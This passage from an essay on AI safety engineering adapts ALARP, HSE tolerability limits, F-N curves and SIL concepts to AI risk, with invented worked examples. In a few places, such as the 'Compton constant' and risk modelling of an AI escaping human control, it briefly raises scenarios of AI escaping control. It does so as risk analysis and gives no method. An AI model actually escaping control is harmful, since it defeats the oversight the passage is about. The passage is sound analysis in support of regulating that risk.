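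Controllability depends on a person noticing the failure in time. A Volpe National Transportation Systems Center study rates an unexpected shutdown of lane centring ASIL B if the driver is supervising it attentively and ASIL D if the driver has stopped paying attention. It covers both cases because inattention is a foreseeable misuse. It cites simulator studies in which drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than usual after less than an hour of automated driving. Other research suggests that drivers may need about ten seconds to refocus on the road, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 300 metres.

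A person who asks a chatbot for a safe dose usually doesn't know the answer, so they are unlikely to notice a confident error. C3 is the prudent rating unless someone qualified checks the advice before the patient acts on it. For the invoice agent, a one-day hold on payments could justify C1 only if an employee examines the held payments and can recognise a false one.

A human approval step deserves the same scrutiny. A coding agent might ask permission before every command, and an engineer who receives 300 requests a day may approve a deletion without reading it. Under the FAA's test for pilots, the request must make the danger recognisable, and the engineer must have time to respond without excessive work. If the request shows only a long script with the deletion on line 212, the agent's developer should rate the hazard as though nobody were checking.

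## Tolerable risk and the ALARP principle

The pressure vessel's limit of one explosion in 20,000 years came from a judgement about what risks people will accept. Chauncey Starr inferred what they will accept from the risks they already ran in return for a technology's benefits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, which he took to be the level of the routine risks of living. His design target was far stricter, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everybody.

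But people may put up with a risk without accepting it. A miner may have no other job option, and a family living beside a chemical plant may not know what it makes. People also judge risks of the same size differently, depending on how much they dread the hazard and whether they chose it. Records of past behaviour can therefore suggest a limit, but somebody still has to decide whether to adopt it.

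### The British framework

ALARP is the duty in British law to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Its test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to define "reasonably practicable" for a mine owner. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes the ruling. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when its burden somewhat exceeds its benefit.

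The court set no numerical limits. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. The document distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones, which people are prepared to take more or less as they are. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for a benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible.

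The framework has three regions.

| Region | One person's yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, almost regardless of cost |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Add precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it gains |
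| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the existing precautions working |

HSE set the limit for workers much as Starr would have, by looking at the risks people already accepted. A risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE then judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower. That limit happened to match the average person's risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, a risk that does not change how people behave.

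After a second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for people living near new nuclear power stations, because new designs could meet it. It kept the limit of 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general. Better technology can raise the standard for new plants without making every older plant intolerable.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to all workplace hazards. It requires operators to follow good practice as a minimum, whatever their risk estimates show. It proposes numerical limits for only a few kinds of harm, such as deaths, so it gives no figure for how often an AI agent may pay a fraudster or delete a database.

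An engineer can use these limits to derive the pressure vessel's tolerable frequency. Suppose that the company wants to keep each worker's total risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times below the limit, and allots a tenth of that to the vessel. Suppose also that an operator works beside the vessel for a fifth of the time and would die if it exploded. The tolerable frequency is

0.00001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.00005 explosions a year

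or one in 20,000 years. The company must still look for further precautions, because the worker's risk is in the middle region.

### Gross disproportion in figures

To compare a precaution's cost with its benefit, analysts put a price on small changes in the risk of death. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending proposals, says this price is not the value of a life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million and could expect one fewer death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, and the rest is financial costs such as lost production.

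Suppose 200 people each face a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, and a safety measure would halve that risk for 20 years.

Statistical lives saved = 200 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.2

Benefit = 0.2 × £2,264,000 = £452,800

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure if it cost more than £452,800. Under ALARP, the operator multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor to find the most it must spend. HSE has no fixed formula for the factor, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

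| Disproportion factor | Most the operator must spend |
|---|---|
| 3 | £1,358,400 |
| 10 | £4,528,000 |

If the 200 people are workers, the operator could probably refuse a measure costing £2 million. If they are neighbours, their risk is already at the limit for the public, so the factor is 10 and the operator must pay for the measure. These sums do not discount future benefits. Discounting them at 1.5% a year would lower the total benefit by about a seventh.

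A second measure that halved the remaining risk would save only 0.1 statistical lives, so the operator would have to spend at most half as much on it. The factor may also fall as the risk moves away from the limit. Eventually the next precaution costs too much for its small gain, and the risk is ALARP.

HSE does not let an operator rely on such a calculation alone, or use it to justify falling below good practice. Inspectors settle most cases by comparing the operator's precautions with good practice. Even in an experienced industry like rail, companies apply the test unevenly. In 2025 the British rail regulator ORR found that they were inconsistent in how they tested what was reasonably practicable. A year later ORR reported that the industry had introduced new training and revised its cost-benefit tool to address this.

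### Applying ALARP to an AI agent

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards and since withdrawn, reduced the test to two questions for the operator: what more could I do, and why have I not done it? A hospital could ask the same about an AI agent that orders its medicines. Suppose the agent's errors would kill one patient every ten years, and having pharmacists review its high-risk orders would prevent 80% of those deaths. The review would save 0.08 statistical lives a year, worth about £181,000. If the hospital treats 20,000 patients a year, each patient's risk is 1 in 200,000, which is low enough to suggest a disproportion factor of 2. The hospital would have to pay for the review unless it cost more than about £362,000 a year.

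The arithmetic works as well for software as for a valve, provided that somebody can estimate the death rate and the share of deaths prevented. The rest of the test is harder to apply, because HSE usually relies on good practice that employers, unions, suppliers and other interested groups have agreed on. For a new technology, it expects operators to follow existing good practice where it applies, consider what else they could do, and weigh each further measure against its cost.

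Suppose one AI developer requires a person to approve every irreversible action by its agents. Under HSE's approach, its rivals would not have to copy this safeguard until the regulator had evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. The developer could also drop the safeguard and return to the accepted standard. If no regulator evaluates such safeguards, they can remain optional for years. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists the lack of established rules and standards among the main obstacles to setting safety requirements for the most capable AI models.

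Competition makes "reasonably practicable" even harder to define. A developer that delays a release by six months to add a safeguard may lose customers to a faster rival, and the *Edwards* test counts time as part of the sacrifice. The developer could argue that losing those customers makes the safeguard not reasonably practicable. HSE would reject that argument for a risk in the intolerable region, where an employer must meet the basic standard even if doing so puts it out of business. In the middle region, a rule that binds every developer removes much of the competitive loss because rivals face the same delay, but a national regulator cannot impose that delay on foreign rivals.

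Developers sometimes argue instead that if they slow down, a less careful company will take the lead. This means that delay would increase the total risk, a claim the developer should have to support with evidence, like any other risk estimate. The developer would need to show how likely the rival is to get ahead and how much more dangerous the rival's system would be.

HSE also wrote the limits for a plant with a limited number of workers and neighbours, whereas an AI model may have hundreds of millions of users. If a model gave each of 500 million users a 1 in a million risk of death per year, it would kill about 500 people a year, yet each user's risk would be at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. Halving the risk would be worth about £566 million a year at HSE's value for preventing a death, but HSE would not normally ask an operator to spend more on safety below that boundary.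 A regulator of AI would therefore need to consider total deaths as well as each person's risk.

### Risks imposed on other people

A dam endangers the people who live below it, while many of those who benefit live further away. HSE uses this example to explain why society must regulate some risks. The people at risk have not agreed to it, and a regulator's decision can shift a risk from one group to another. HSE's remedy is for the public to discuss these risks, and then for society to decide through representative institutions and the courts.

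The hospital's patients bear the risk of the medicine-ordering agent, but they may also benefit if it leaves nurses more time for care. Someone who loses their savings to a criminal using an AI model to imitate a relative's voice may never have used the model. The developer and its customers receive the benefits, and a cost-benefit calculation can weigh these against the victim's loss without showing that different people gain and lose.

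The British framework gives outsiders some protection. Its limit for the public is ten times stricter than for workers, who are paid, and its disproportion factor favours safety when an operator weighs its own costs against other people's lives. An inspector can find a power station's neighbours on a map and estimate the risk to the most exposed person. But for an AI model that anyone can use to deceive anyone else, the regulator would have to identify the exposed groups from the kinds of harm, for example by treating elderly people as a separate group when assessing voice fraud.

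### When the possible harm has no limit

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety-critical systems at the University of York, point out a problem with calculating the risk of an advanced AI from probability and severity. An existential catastrophe would appear to have infinite severity, so releasing a model with even a negligible chance of causing one would carry infinite risk. The calculation would then give the same result for a careful developer as for a reckless one.

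Feakins and colleagues reply that ALARP eases the problem, because the person or organisation responsible for the risk may decide to release the system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

This reply works only if the harm has a finite value, which someone has to assign before ALARP can be used. If a catastrophe is infinitely bad, even a tiny reduction in its probability has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to that. The developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever, or never release the model.

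A safeguard that lowered the probability of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 statistical lives among the roughly 8 billion people now alive. At HSE's value, those lives are worth about £18 billion, and with a factor of 10 a developer would have to spend up to £181 billion on the safeguard. If it lowered the probability by only one in a billion, the maximum would be £181 million. The required spending therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. In the American reactor dispute, estimates of a much better understood failure differed by a factor of more than a trillion. It is also doubtful whether a price based on small changes in risk applies to the death of everyone, and the calculation leaves out future generations.

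HSE's framework has an earlier test that Feakins and colleagues do not use in their reply. Before weighing costs, the regulator asks whether the risk is so great, or the outcome so unacceptable, that it must refuse the activity. Limits on individual risk are not enough to decide this for extinction. If there is a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everybody dies, each person's yearly risk is also one in a million, which is at the boundary of the broadly acceptable region. A regulator would need a separate limit for events that kill many people at once.

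### Who should set the threshold

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI developers have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. In their account, legislators, regulators and experts set the limits for nuclear power and other dangerous technologies through democratic deliberation, even during the Cold War, but no comparable process has set limits for AI. Developers and AI safety organisations have set their own standards instead, and Khlaaf and Myers West say these groups use an alleged arms race with China to justify faster adoption and weaker safeguards, especially in military systems.

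They also object to how developers state their commitments. A promise that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe gives no permitted probability and does not define "catastrophe", so an assessor cannot check whether the developer has kept it. They cite Starr's view that the technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk, and that it is a sign of autocracy when the technologist also decides how much risk is tolerable.

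The history is less democratic than this account suggests. The staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission chose their one-in-a-million target informally, and Starr himself recommended limits for nuclear power. In Britain, a working group led by HSE's director general wrote the tolerability document with advice from outside specialists. HSE then published the public's comments, and the Hinkley Point inquiry examined the document closely. HSE could also grant or refuse a reactor license without interference from the nuclear industry.

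Khlaaf and Myers West's objection still has force, because an AI developer that sets its own limit has a financial interest in a loose one. The British example suggests a remedy in which developers supply the risk estimates and a public body proposes a limit, invites objections and gives its reasons. People exposed to the risk could then challenge the limit before a developer relied on it, though this would not guarantee a good one.

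### Human error as the yardstick

Khlaaf and Myers West reject proposals to use the average person's performance at the same job as a safety threshold for AI systems. They rely on Khlaaf's distinction between meeting an intent and avoiding harm. They add that AI systems fail in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures, and that people have already used misleading comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable self-driving cars.

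There is nevertheless a strong case for comparing an AI system's risk with that of the person it would replace. The alternative to an agent that orders medicines is a doctor who is sometimes tired or misreads a chart. If the agent would cause half as many deaths as the doctor, a hospital that rejects it for missing an absolute limit allows more patients to die. This comparison applies HSE's reasoning that people who refuse one risk should consider which other risk they are choosing instead.

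A fair comparison has to include everything that happens after the error. In this invented example, a pharmacist checks every order and is used to doctors' mistakes.

| | Doctor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders per million | 100 | 50 |
| Share that the pharmacist misses | 5% | 20% |
| Dangerous orders per million that reach a patient | 5 | 10 |

The agent makes half as many dangerous errors, but twice as many reach patients because its errors are unfamiliar and harder to catch. This supports Khlaaf and Myers West's point about different kinds of failure, but it also shows that a hospital can measure the effect. Averages can also hide other differences. The agent might do better than doctors for most adults but worse for newborns, and a hospital might place far more orders once each one took less time.

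It also matters which person the system is compared with. The average driver's accident record includes crashes by people who were drunk or exhausted, so a self-driving car could beat the average and still be more dangerous than a sober, rested driver. For an AI system in a hospital, a better comparison would be a competent doctor working with the usual checks.

Human performance is most useful as a minimum standard. An agent that harms more patients than the doctors it replaces needs some other strong justification, but harming fewer does not necessarily meet the ALARP test. If adding a dose limit to the pharmacy's software would cost £50,000 and prevent one death over the software's lifetime, the hospital must add it even if the agent is already safer than the hospital's doctors.

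## Societal risk criteria, F-N curves and AI catastrophe

Suppose one factory kills one of its 1,000 neighbours every ten years on average, while another kills all 1,000 of its neighbours in a single explosion once in 10,000 years. In both places a neighbour's yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000, and deaths average one every ten years. A limit on individual risk treats the two factories alike, although only the second can destroy a whole community. Regulators call the risk of such an event societal risk.

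Companies often confuse individual and societal risk. The limit on each person's risk stays the same however many others share that risk, and the number of deaths matters only to the societal criterion. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe a common mistake in the British chemical industry, which is to reason that if one person may face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, then ten people may face only 1 in a million.

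### Building an F-N curve

An F-N curve shows the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. The table gives the figures for an invented chemical plant that could have four kinds of accident.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Times a year | N or more deaths, times a year (F) | Limit at slope −1 | Limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash fire | 2 | 0.002 | 0.00261 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
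| Tanker leak | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00061 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Tank explosion | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Toxic cloud | 400 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000025 | 0.000003 |

To find F, the analyst starts with the worst accident and adds the frequency of each less severe one in turn. Only the toxic cloud can kill 400 people. Either the cloud or the explosion can kill at least 50, so F for 50 deaths is 0.00001 + 0.0001 = 0.00011. The analyst then plots F against N on logarithmic axes and checks whether the curve stays below a straight criterion line.

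A point and a slope define that line. The British point comes from HSE, which proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based its criteria on a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations endangered nearby residents. Parliament discussed the risk, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements.

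HSE's 2001 document gives no slope. Its later guidance for chemical sites, since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1 through the same point, and put the boundary of the broadly acceptable region about a hundred times lower. The limit for any other number of deaths is then

F = 0.0002 × (50 ÷ N)ᵃ

where a is 1 for a slope of −1 and 2 for a slope of −2. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, points out that F times N is then the same everywhere on the line. On the British line it is 0.01 deaths a year.

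The Netherlands has used the steeper slope of −2 for industrial sites, which requires an accident with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times rarer. The invented plant meets the limit at every point with a slope of −1, but with a slope of −2 through the British point, its toxic cloud is about three times as frequent as the limit allows.

TU Delft's online textbook page *Safety Standards* calls the first slope risk neutral and the second risk averse. The steeper line allows 50-death accidents to cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year but 400-death accidents only 0.00125, so a death counts eight times as heavily when it is one of 400. The textbook's reason for the steeper line is that people may mind losing 1,000 lives in one explosion more than losing 1,000 in separate traffic accidents. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* adds that a steep line favours designs with less potential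 for a large accident. For example, a company might store its chlorine in small quantities even if the extra handling caused more minor leaks.

Regulators disagree about whether to build in an aversion to large accidents, and TÜV Rheinland finds especially wide variation between national criteria. HSE's guidance told inspectors to rely on average deaths per year because recent research had questioned explicit formulas for this aversion.

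### Extending the line to everyone

Nothing in the arithmetic stops the British line at 400 deaths. For an event that kills all 8 billion people, the limits are

Slope −1: 0.0002 × 50 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year

Slope −2: 0.0002 × (50 ÷ 8,000,000,000)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹ a year

The first is once in 800 billion years, nearly sixty times the age of the universe, and the second is 160 million times stricter.

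The choice between slopes changes the limit for a 400-death accident by a factor of eight, but it changes the limit for extinction by a factor of 160 million. The size of the second factor is a good reason to distrust both extinction limits, and nobody chose either slope with extinction in mind. HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

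Natural extinction risk also exceeds the limit. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcast Clearer Thinking that his best guess for the risk of human extinction from natural causes, such as supervolcanoes and asteroids, is about 1 in 10,000 per century. That is about one in a million per year, or 800,000 times the looser of the two limits. A technology that just met the limit would add imperceptibly to this existing risk. A technology that cut natural extinction risk by a tenth could fail the limit and still make extinction less likely overall.

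So extrapolating a rule for chemical plants does not give a usable limit for extinction. Anyone who wants such a limit will have to defend it directly, as a few people have tried to do.

### Proposed limits and current forecasts

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set off a runaway fusion reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project, discussed the danger with the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. Accounts of what he told her differ. He is usually reported to have said that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. A news story, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, says instead that he approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, about a ninth of the usual figure.

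The story reports that the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. This would be an estimate of the risk, and someone would still have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, proposed a limit on extinction risk in testimony on 2 December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that the risk people would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year", as quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He wanted this risk to be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. He told Handelsblatt (2026), a German business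 newspaper, that the acceptable level for human extinction would presumably be zero. No developer could demonstrate zero risk, so the figure from his testimony is more useful to compare with forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May–June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction. It defines a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population, that threshold is about 800 million deaths, far short of extinction. The institute's later post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the experts' overall forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

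These are probabilities over different periods, so they need converting before anyone can compare them with a yearly limit. If the risk is constant,

yearly rate = −ln(1 − P) ÷ number of years

which for a small P is close to P divided by the number of years. From mid-2026 to the end of 2050 is 24.5 years, so 2% becomes about 0.0008 a year, or 1 in 1,200. The forecasts for 2030 and 2100 both come to about 0.0007, so the assumption of a constant rate fits the experts' answers fairly well.

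There are many other estimates, and they define "catastrophe" in different ways. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts judged that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. The study's examples of such an outcome are a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so a catastrophe in this sense may involve no deaths.

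| Figure | Event | As stated | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits** | | | |
| HSE, for one industrial site | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Compton | Destruction of the world by one test | 3 in a million, or 1 in 3 million | A single decision |
| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million a year | 10⁻⁸ |
| British line extended, slope −1 | 8 billion deaths | – | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
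| **Forecasts** | | | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 | 0.04 |
| Saeri and colleagues, each of 18 risks | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | Over 10% in five years | Over 0.02 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | More than 10% of people die because of AI | 2% by 2050 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |

Compton's figure of three in a million is not a yearly rate, because the test was a single decision. If governments took that risk once a year, the yearly risk would be 300 times Russell's limit.

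Comparing risks without converting them to the same time period can produce a large error. In a column on Russell's proposals, Tanit Koch compares the annual limit of 1 in 100 million with the roughly one-in-ten risk that some chief executives acknowledge, and reports Russell's conclusion that the world is "off by a factor of 10m". But the one-in-ten figure is normally a chance over decades. Spread over 25 years, that risk is about 0.4% a year, which exceeds the limit by a factor of about 400,000.

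The experts forecast a catastrophe less severe than extinction, so their figure can't be compared directly with Russell's limit. But if only one in 1,000 such catastrophes led to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction would be 8 × 10⁻⁷, still 80 times his limit. The risk would meet his limit only if the forecasts were far too high or if extinction were extremely unlikely even after a catastrophe on that scale.

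The forecasts also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1%. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, the median rises to 5%. In their written reasons, forecasters mostly agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

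For the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Superforecasters put the chance of this event by 2050 at 70%, while the public put it at 35%.

The number 50 also appears in AI law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses harm to more than 50 people in its definition of catastrophic risk, and a draft bill that Anthropic published in 2026 also uses a threshold of 50. Both define which events count as catastrophes, while HSE's criterion combines a number of deaths with a frequency, so an assessor can compare it with a risk estimate. A definition alone does not distinguish a model likely to cause such an event once in ten years from one likely to do so once in 10,000 years.

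### Inconsistent decisions

A plant can fail a criterion line even though it kills fewer people on average than a plant that passes. Evans and Verlander (1997) object in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such lines can give unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent. In an invented example, Plant A has only one possible accident, which kills 50 people and happens 0.00021 times a year. That is just above the British limit, so the plant fails. Plant B's curve runs just below the line from one death to 1,000, so it passes. Yet Plant A kills an average of one person every 95 years and Plant B kills one every 13 years, because Plant B is close to the limit at every size of accident.

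Evans and Verlander would replace the line with decision theory's rule of choosing the option with the least expected disutility, or average harm. A regulator who especially dislikes large disasters can still give deaths in them extra weight. Plant A would be preferable unless that weight was large enough to reverse the order.

Average harm from AI, like the ALARP calculation for human extinction, depends mostly on a probability that nobody can measure. An F-N curve at least separates well-measured small accidents from guesses about large ones. HSE acknowledges that such curves have drawbacks but says they have proved helpful "in the absence of much else". A regulator could reasonably use average harm to choose between safeguards and keep a separate limit for the largest events.

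### Whose limit is it?

HSE's limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. If 200 sites each just met the limit, together they would produce an accident with at least 50 deaths about once in 25 years. The experts' forecast of a major AI event implies the same yearly rate, which is 200 times the limit for one site but equal to the combined limit for 200. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the forecast covers AI throughout the world and includes events that cause only financial damage.

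To use such a limit, an AI regulator would have to decide what counts as a site. HSE's definition includes cross-country pipelines and railway lines that carry dangerous goods, so an activity can be spread over a wide area. By analogy, one developer's model could count as a single activity wherever it runs, which also makes sense because copies of a model may fail together. But if ten developers each received the full allowance, the permitted risk to everybody would be ten times as high and would rise with each new developer.

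Russell's limit raises the opposite difficulty, because it covers the whole human race and someone would have to divide it among AI developers. Ten developers with equal shares could each impose an extinction risk of one in a billion a year. Stanley and colleagues describe the same step in chemical plants, where companies must divide a limit for the whole site before they can set a target for one accident. A site has one owner who can do this, but no one has comparable authority over AI developers in several countries. Some disasters would also involve more than one developer. An attacker might plan with one company's model and write the software with another's, and it would be hard to say whose allowance the attack used.

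### Probabilities that nobody has observed

Analysts can check estimates of how often tankers leak against records, but they have no such records for a first AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, which range from 0% for Yann LeCun to about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to how familiar the experts are with the main arguments about AI safety. It also describes one camp that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they cannot.

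The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure, with individual answers from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July, but this is evidence of skill on questions that have already been settled, and that skill may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. The same doubt applies to human forecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's review of its earlier tournament on existential risk, leaves open how short-term accuracy relates to longer-term accuracy, which the institute hopes to examine as forecasts for 2030 come due.

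A numerical limit also gives developers a reason to underestimate their risk. Under Russell's limit, a company that estimated its risk at one in a million a year would have to stop, while a rival with the same model and an estimate of one in a billion could continue. General Electric's estimate in the reactor dispute shows how far off such a figure can be when the company making it wants approval.

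A developer that releases a model is already guessing that the risk is low enough, even if it gives no number. A written estimate lets outsiders see and challenge the assumptions behind that guess. The regulator could also require estimates from people with no stake in the release, and compare the limit with the top of their range instead of the middle. The most pessimistic credible expert's estimate would then often be enough to block a release, which is a real drawback, and developers would object.

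*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes another way to rely less on guesswork, which is to limit the probability of an event that could lead to harm, such as the theft of a model. Analysts can usually estimate the probability of theft more easily than the number of resulting deaths. According to the paper, however, a tolerable level is then harder to choose, because only some thefts would lead to deaths. The paper does not propose risk thresholds as the only test.

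### What current risk models can estimate

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The second report models the harm from several kinds of cyberattack without AI, then uses AI models' scores on two tests of hacking ability to estimate how much AI changes each factor in the calculation. It combines the estimates in a network of linked probabilities and uses repeated random sampling to produce a range for the result.

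With invented numbers, the reasoning for one kind of attack is as follows.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks per group each year | 10 | 20 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 3% |
| Average damage | £1 million | £1 million |
| **Expected damage a year** | **£20 million** | **£60 million** |

Researchers can check the first column against police and insurance records. The second depends on judgements about how a test score translates into success in attacking a real hospital or bank. SaferAI used both human experts and language models to make these judgements. The method is most informative about relative changes. It can show that AI triples the expected damage from a familiar crime, and that more frequent attacks contribute more to the increase than more effective ones. It can also show which uncertain factor most deserves further research.

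AI systems have never escaped control and killed millions of people, so we cannot calculate the risk of this happening from its past frequency. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting from experts' beliefs in such cases and updating them with Bayesian statistics as test results arrive.

Suppose that an expert sees a 1% chance that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A test gives a positive result for 90% of models that have this ability and 10% of models that don't. After a positive result, the expert's probability should rise to

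(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083

or about 8%. A colleague who began at 0.01% would reach only 0.09%. Both have learned from the test, but they began a factor of 100 apart and still differ by a factor of more than 90. Much stronger evidence would bring them together, and for the rarest and worst events such evidence is hard to get without the event itself.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says risk modelling for the most advanced AI is still at an early stage compared with that in other safety-critical industries. It notes that expert judgement may be necessary for rare, severe events with little historical data, but that researchers have barely explored how to use it for AI or where it fails.

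Even a good risk estimate would need a limit to compare it with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 7% for how it set its risk tolerance, because its framework referred to "severe public safety risks" without saying what probability of them the company would accept. The paper recommends that developers state the most risk they will accept in each area as a probability and a severity, such as the number of deaths or the amount of economic damage.

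## Why failure rates fit hardware better than software and learned behaviour

The shut-off valve's failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour means about 18 out of 1,000 valves seize in a year. They seize at different times because each one corrodes or collects dirt at its own pace. The same rate will probably apply to another valve of the same make in similar service.

Suppose the program controlling the valve misreads the pressure whenever two sensors report in the same millisecond. Every copy has this fault from the first day, so installing a fresh one makes no difference. The program may fail within the hour in a plant where the sensors report together, but it never fails if they always report at different times.

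According to Redmill, engineers used to calculate a system's reliability by combining the failure rates of its components, which left out errors in specification and design. This omission became serious when software took over safety functions, because software does not wear out and all its faults are systematic.

### One label for two jobs

*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces the SIL to HSE guidelines on programmable electronics. Engineers expected such systems to contain design faults and thought they could not treat these faults probabilistically, so HSE used levels of integrity instead. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels, and a SIL became both a target for the safety function and a label for a set of software development methods. This implies that software written with the SIL 2 methods will fail no more often than SIL 2 allows.

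Other standards of the time were more cautious about numbers. Redmill describes a 1994 guideline for the British motor industry, which required only that a failure leaving a car uncontrollable should be "extremely improbable". The guideline recognised that nobody could measure such low rates for software with confidence. Under a British defence standard from 1996, developers could claim nothing better than "remote", the fourth of six frequency categories, even for a function built to the strictest level. A developer who needed "improbable" had to add a second function.

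Redmill warns that following the prescribed process does not show that the software meets the target, because the methods listed for each SIL only reflect their authors' judgement about what would support a reasonable claim. A developer who meets the target usually can't prove it. The process increases general confidence in the software but doesn't show how it is most likely to fail. Redmill recommends studying the possible failures directly, so that designers can add safeguards against the worst ones.

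Bishop objects that software inherits the SIL of the whole function, whatever the design around it. If a plant has two shutdown systems running separately written programs, both programs must meet the full requirements, even though an accident would require both to fail. Bishop also argues that there is no technical basis for linking the recommended methods to a failure rate. Good commercial practice might leave three faults per thousand lines of code, or three in a 1,000-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program, so the same methods are unlikely to produce the same failure rate in both.

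### From faults to a failure rate

Bishop proposes a different link, based on how many faults remain and how long the software has been tested. If testers run a program for T hours under realistic conditions, and developers fix each fault after it has caused d failures, the failure rate afterwards is at most

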